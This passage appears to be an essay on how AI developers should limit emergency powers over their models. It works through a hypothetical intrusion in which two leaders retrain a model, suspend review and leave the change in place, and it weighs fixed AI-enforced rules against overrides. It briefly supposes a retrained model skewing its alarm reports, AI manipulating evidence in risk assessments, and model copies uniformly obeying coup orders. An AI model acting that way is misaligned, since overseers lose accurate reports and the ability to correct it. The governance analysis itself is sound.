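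On Monday, intruders enter the company's network with stolen staff accounts, and a central halt stops the affected jobs within a minute. If the two leaders' emergency power only let them stop jobs, abuse could go no further than the halt, because any repair would need five approvals. But the company relies on the model to defend its network, so a long halt would leave the network exposed. If the company kept an earlier, already approved version of the model ready to run, it could use that version while waiting for the five approvals.

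On Tuesday, the two leaders approve an urgent change. Engineers retrain the model to put the incident team's instructions above everyone else's, because the intruders are posing as staff. The change looks like a stricter safeguard, since the model now obeys fewer people, so a rule that allowed only stricter safeguards in an emergency might permit it. It is safer to leave the most dangerous actions out of every emergency level, as Brucker and Petritsch's model does. Two people could then restore an approved version, block a type of request or switch off a feature, but not change whom the model obeys, what it reports to its monitors, or who approves changes.

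On Wednesday, the two leaders suspend the review. They can give good reasons, since the reviewers' accounts may be among those stolen and the investigation is confidential. Reviewers with separate accounts, whom the leaders could not dismiss or lock out, could have continued it. The company could also make every emergency change lapse after 72 hours unless the reviewers confirm it, so suspending the review would cause the change to lapse.

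Three weeks later, the intruders are gone, but the model is still altered. Even if the leaders gave up their special power, the model would keep its new priorities, and removing them would take five approvals. The company has also used the model to help train its successor. So the expiry must apply to the change as well as to the power. On a fixed date, the company would have to restore the saved version and withdraw anything built with the altered one, unless five of the seven approved keeping them. French police kept their emergency powers after 2017 because Parliament voted for them, but without this rule, the company's alteration would become permanent without a vote.

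Checking the successor would offer another chance to catch the problem. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In the hypothetical case, that documentation would have to cover the altered model's part in the work.

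In the fourth week, the leaders consider whether the emergency is over. There are too many log entries for people to read, so the altered model sorts them and reports anything suspicious. If the retraining made the model more likely to report instructions from outside the incident team as attacks, its reports could prolong the emergency even if nobody intended that.

Suppose the emergency ends after four consecutive weeks without an alarm. If the model raises a false alarm in 5% of weeks, the emergency lasts 4.6 weeks on average. At 50%, it lasts 30 weeks, and at 80%, about 15 years. If the emergency instead ended on a fixed date unless five of the seven renewed it, its end would not depend on the alarms. Those five would still need evidence about the danger, so people outside the incident team should check the logs with another developer's model or the version saved before the change.

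Developers already use AI for parts of this work. OpenAI has automated investigators that examine its models' actions and reasoning for signs of misconduct. Anthropic plans to use AI to search its development records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. Under its policy, once AI does much of the analysis behind risk assessments, the people judging them should consider whether AI has manipulated the evidence.

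Five safeguards give good protection only if different people control them. If the two leaders could switch off all five, the company would be relying entirely on their intentions.

The restrictions also have drawbacks. If the intruders had corrupted every saved version, the company would have to keep the model off until five people approved a repair. Automatic reversal would also undo good changes. OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by what it monitors, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) asks whether the company will make its emergency safeguards permanent. With automatic reversal, the company would lose such monitoring unless enough people voted to keep it. It could avoid this by letting stricter monitoring continue until the ordinary review, as long as the reviewers agreed that it was stricter.

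### What differs from human emergencies

When Yoon declared martial law, he needed soldiers, police and ministers to cooperate, and some of them hesitated. Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officers, each with an independent 5% chance of refusing or warning somebody. The chance that all 100 obey without warning anybody is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. Copies of one model share the same training and will tend to make the same choice, so if 100 copies did the work instead, the chance could be close to 95%.

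The same uniformity can protect people. If a developer trained a model to refuse such orders reliably, every copy would refuse, whereas some human officers might be frightened into obeying. Davidson and colleagues therefore want developers to include rules against helping with coups in the documents that govern their models' behaviour. But one retraining could remove the refusal from every copy, so two people should not be able to approve that change in an emergency.

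Emergency changes to a model are also harder to identify afterwards than emergency changes to the law. Any German could read the Reichstag Fire Decree and see which rights it suspended, but nobody can read a model's parameters this way, and testers may miss a loyalty that appears only in situations they did not try. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors examine the training data and code as well as the model, which is possible only if staff kept complete records during the emergency.

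A developer has one advantage over a state, which is that it can save an exact copy of a model before changing it and restore that copy later. Germany, for example, could not restore the parliament it had before the election of September 1930. The developer loses this advantage if the person who made the change can also delete the copy, so someone else should hold one.

The third difference, that leaders may not need to persuade any staff, is only partly true today. Engineers still train models and can object. Anthropic lets staff report suspected breaches of its policy anonymously, and complaints about the officer can go to a board member. It gives each full risk report to at least 200 employees. Until July 2026 it had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance, but it narrowed the group because the company had grown and some of the information was sensitive.

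Suppose each reader of such a report has an independent 1% chance of publicly exposing a serious abuse. The chance that at least one reader does so is 87% with 200 readers, but 18% with 20. As AI takes over more engineering work, fewer people may be able to notice an abuse. A company could partly make up for this by giving outside reviewers the same access that its engineers used to have.

### Rules that nobody can override

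A designer who concluded that every emergency exception was too dangerous might let AI enforce fixed rules with no override. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that an institution run this way could pursue the same goals for millions of years or more if it were also strong enough to defend itself. Human institutions change partly because their members die and successors interpret the rules differently. AI systems could store the rules in many exact copies, correct errors by comparing them, and check each new generation of systems against the originals. Such stability may be possible, but that does not make it desirable. Davidson and colleagues warn that coup leaders could use AI in a similar way to stay in power indefinitely.

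The argument against having any override is that somebody will eventually capture it. If the chance of capture is 0.1% a year, it is about 10% over a century and 63% over a thousand years. Without an override, nobody could use an invented emergency to escape the rules. The rules could also be narrow. For example, an institution could leave most political questions open if it only prevented people from making powerful AI systems personally loyal to them.

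The argument against having no override is that the people who write the rules will make mistakes, as Tunisia's drafters did with their constitutional court. Polish nobles valued the liberum veto for more than a century, and if an AI institution had enforced it with no override, the reformers of 1791 could not have abolished it.

If fixed rules have a 10% chance of containing a disastrous error from the start, and there is a 0.1% chance each year that someone uses an override to seize control, the two risks are equal after about 105 years. Beyond that, the institution with an override looks more dangerous. But this assumes that nobody ever recovers from a seizure of control, and that good rules stay good. If there is a 1% chance each year that changed circumstances make a fixed rule disastrous, the chance over a century is 63%, and nobody could repair the rule. The case for some way to amend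 the rules is therefore stronger when the world changes faster.

Supporters of fixed rules can reply that a few narrow rules would go out of date slowly. Keeping the rules few and narrow helps, but even a ban on personally loyal AI needs a definition of loyalty, a word that could cover both an assistant that keeps its user's secrets and an army that obeys a dictator. If the definition is poor, an institution could keep applying it long after everybody has recognised the mistake.

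A stop-only override would let people switch the institution off but not rewrite its goals. A faction that wanted loyal AI systems could still abuse it, because the faction would only have to stop the institution that prevented such systems. The jobs that OpenAI's Control Room controls stop when it does. If stopping the institution likewise stopped the powerful AI systems it supervised, the faction would gain much less. But a society that depended on those systems for food or electricity might not be able to go without them, and a faction could blackmail it by threatening a stop.

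A slow amendment process seems better than no override or a fast one. For example, the institution could accept a change if several independent bodies approved it by large majorities in two votes five years apart. A patient faction might still win both votes, perhaps by using persuasive AI or by changing who could vote, as happened in Germany in 1933. But it would have to keep its majorities for five years while opponents could see what it was doing and organise against it. The main drawback is that a disastrous rule would stay in force for at least five years, and some disasters would happen before then.

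Developers' own rules are far less permanent than this. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. The changes ranged from clearer wording to new powers for the Trust. For now, the more likely danger is that a few people can change the rules too easily.
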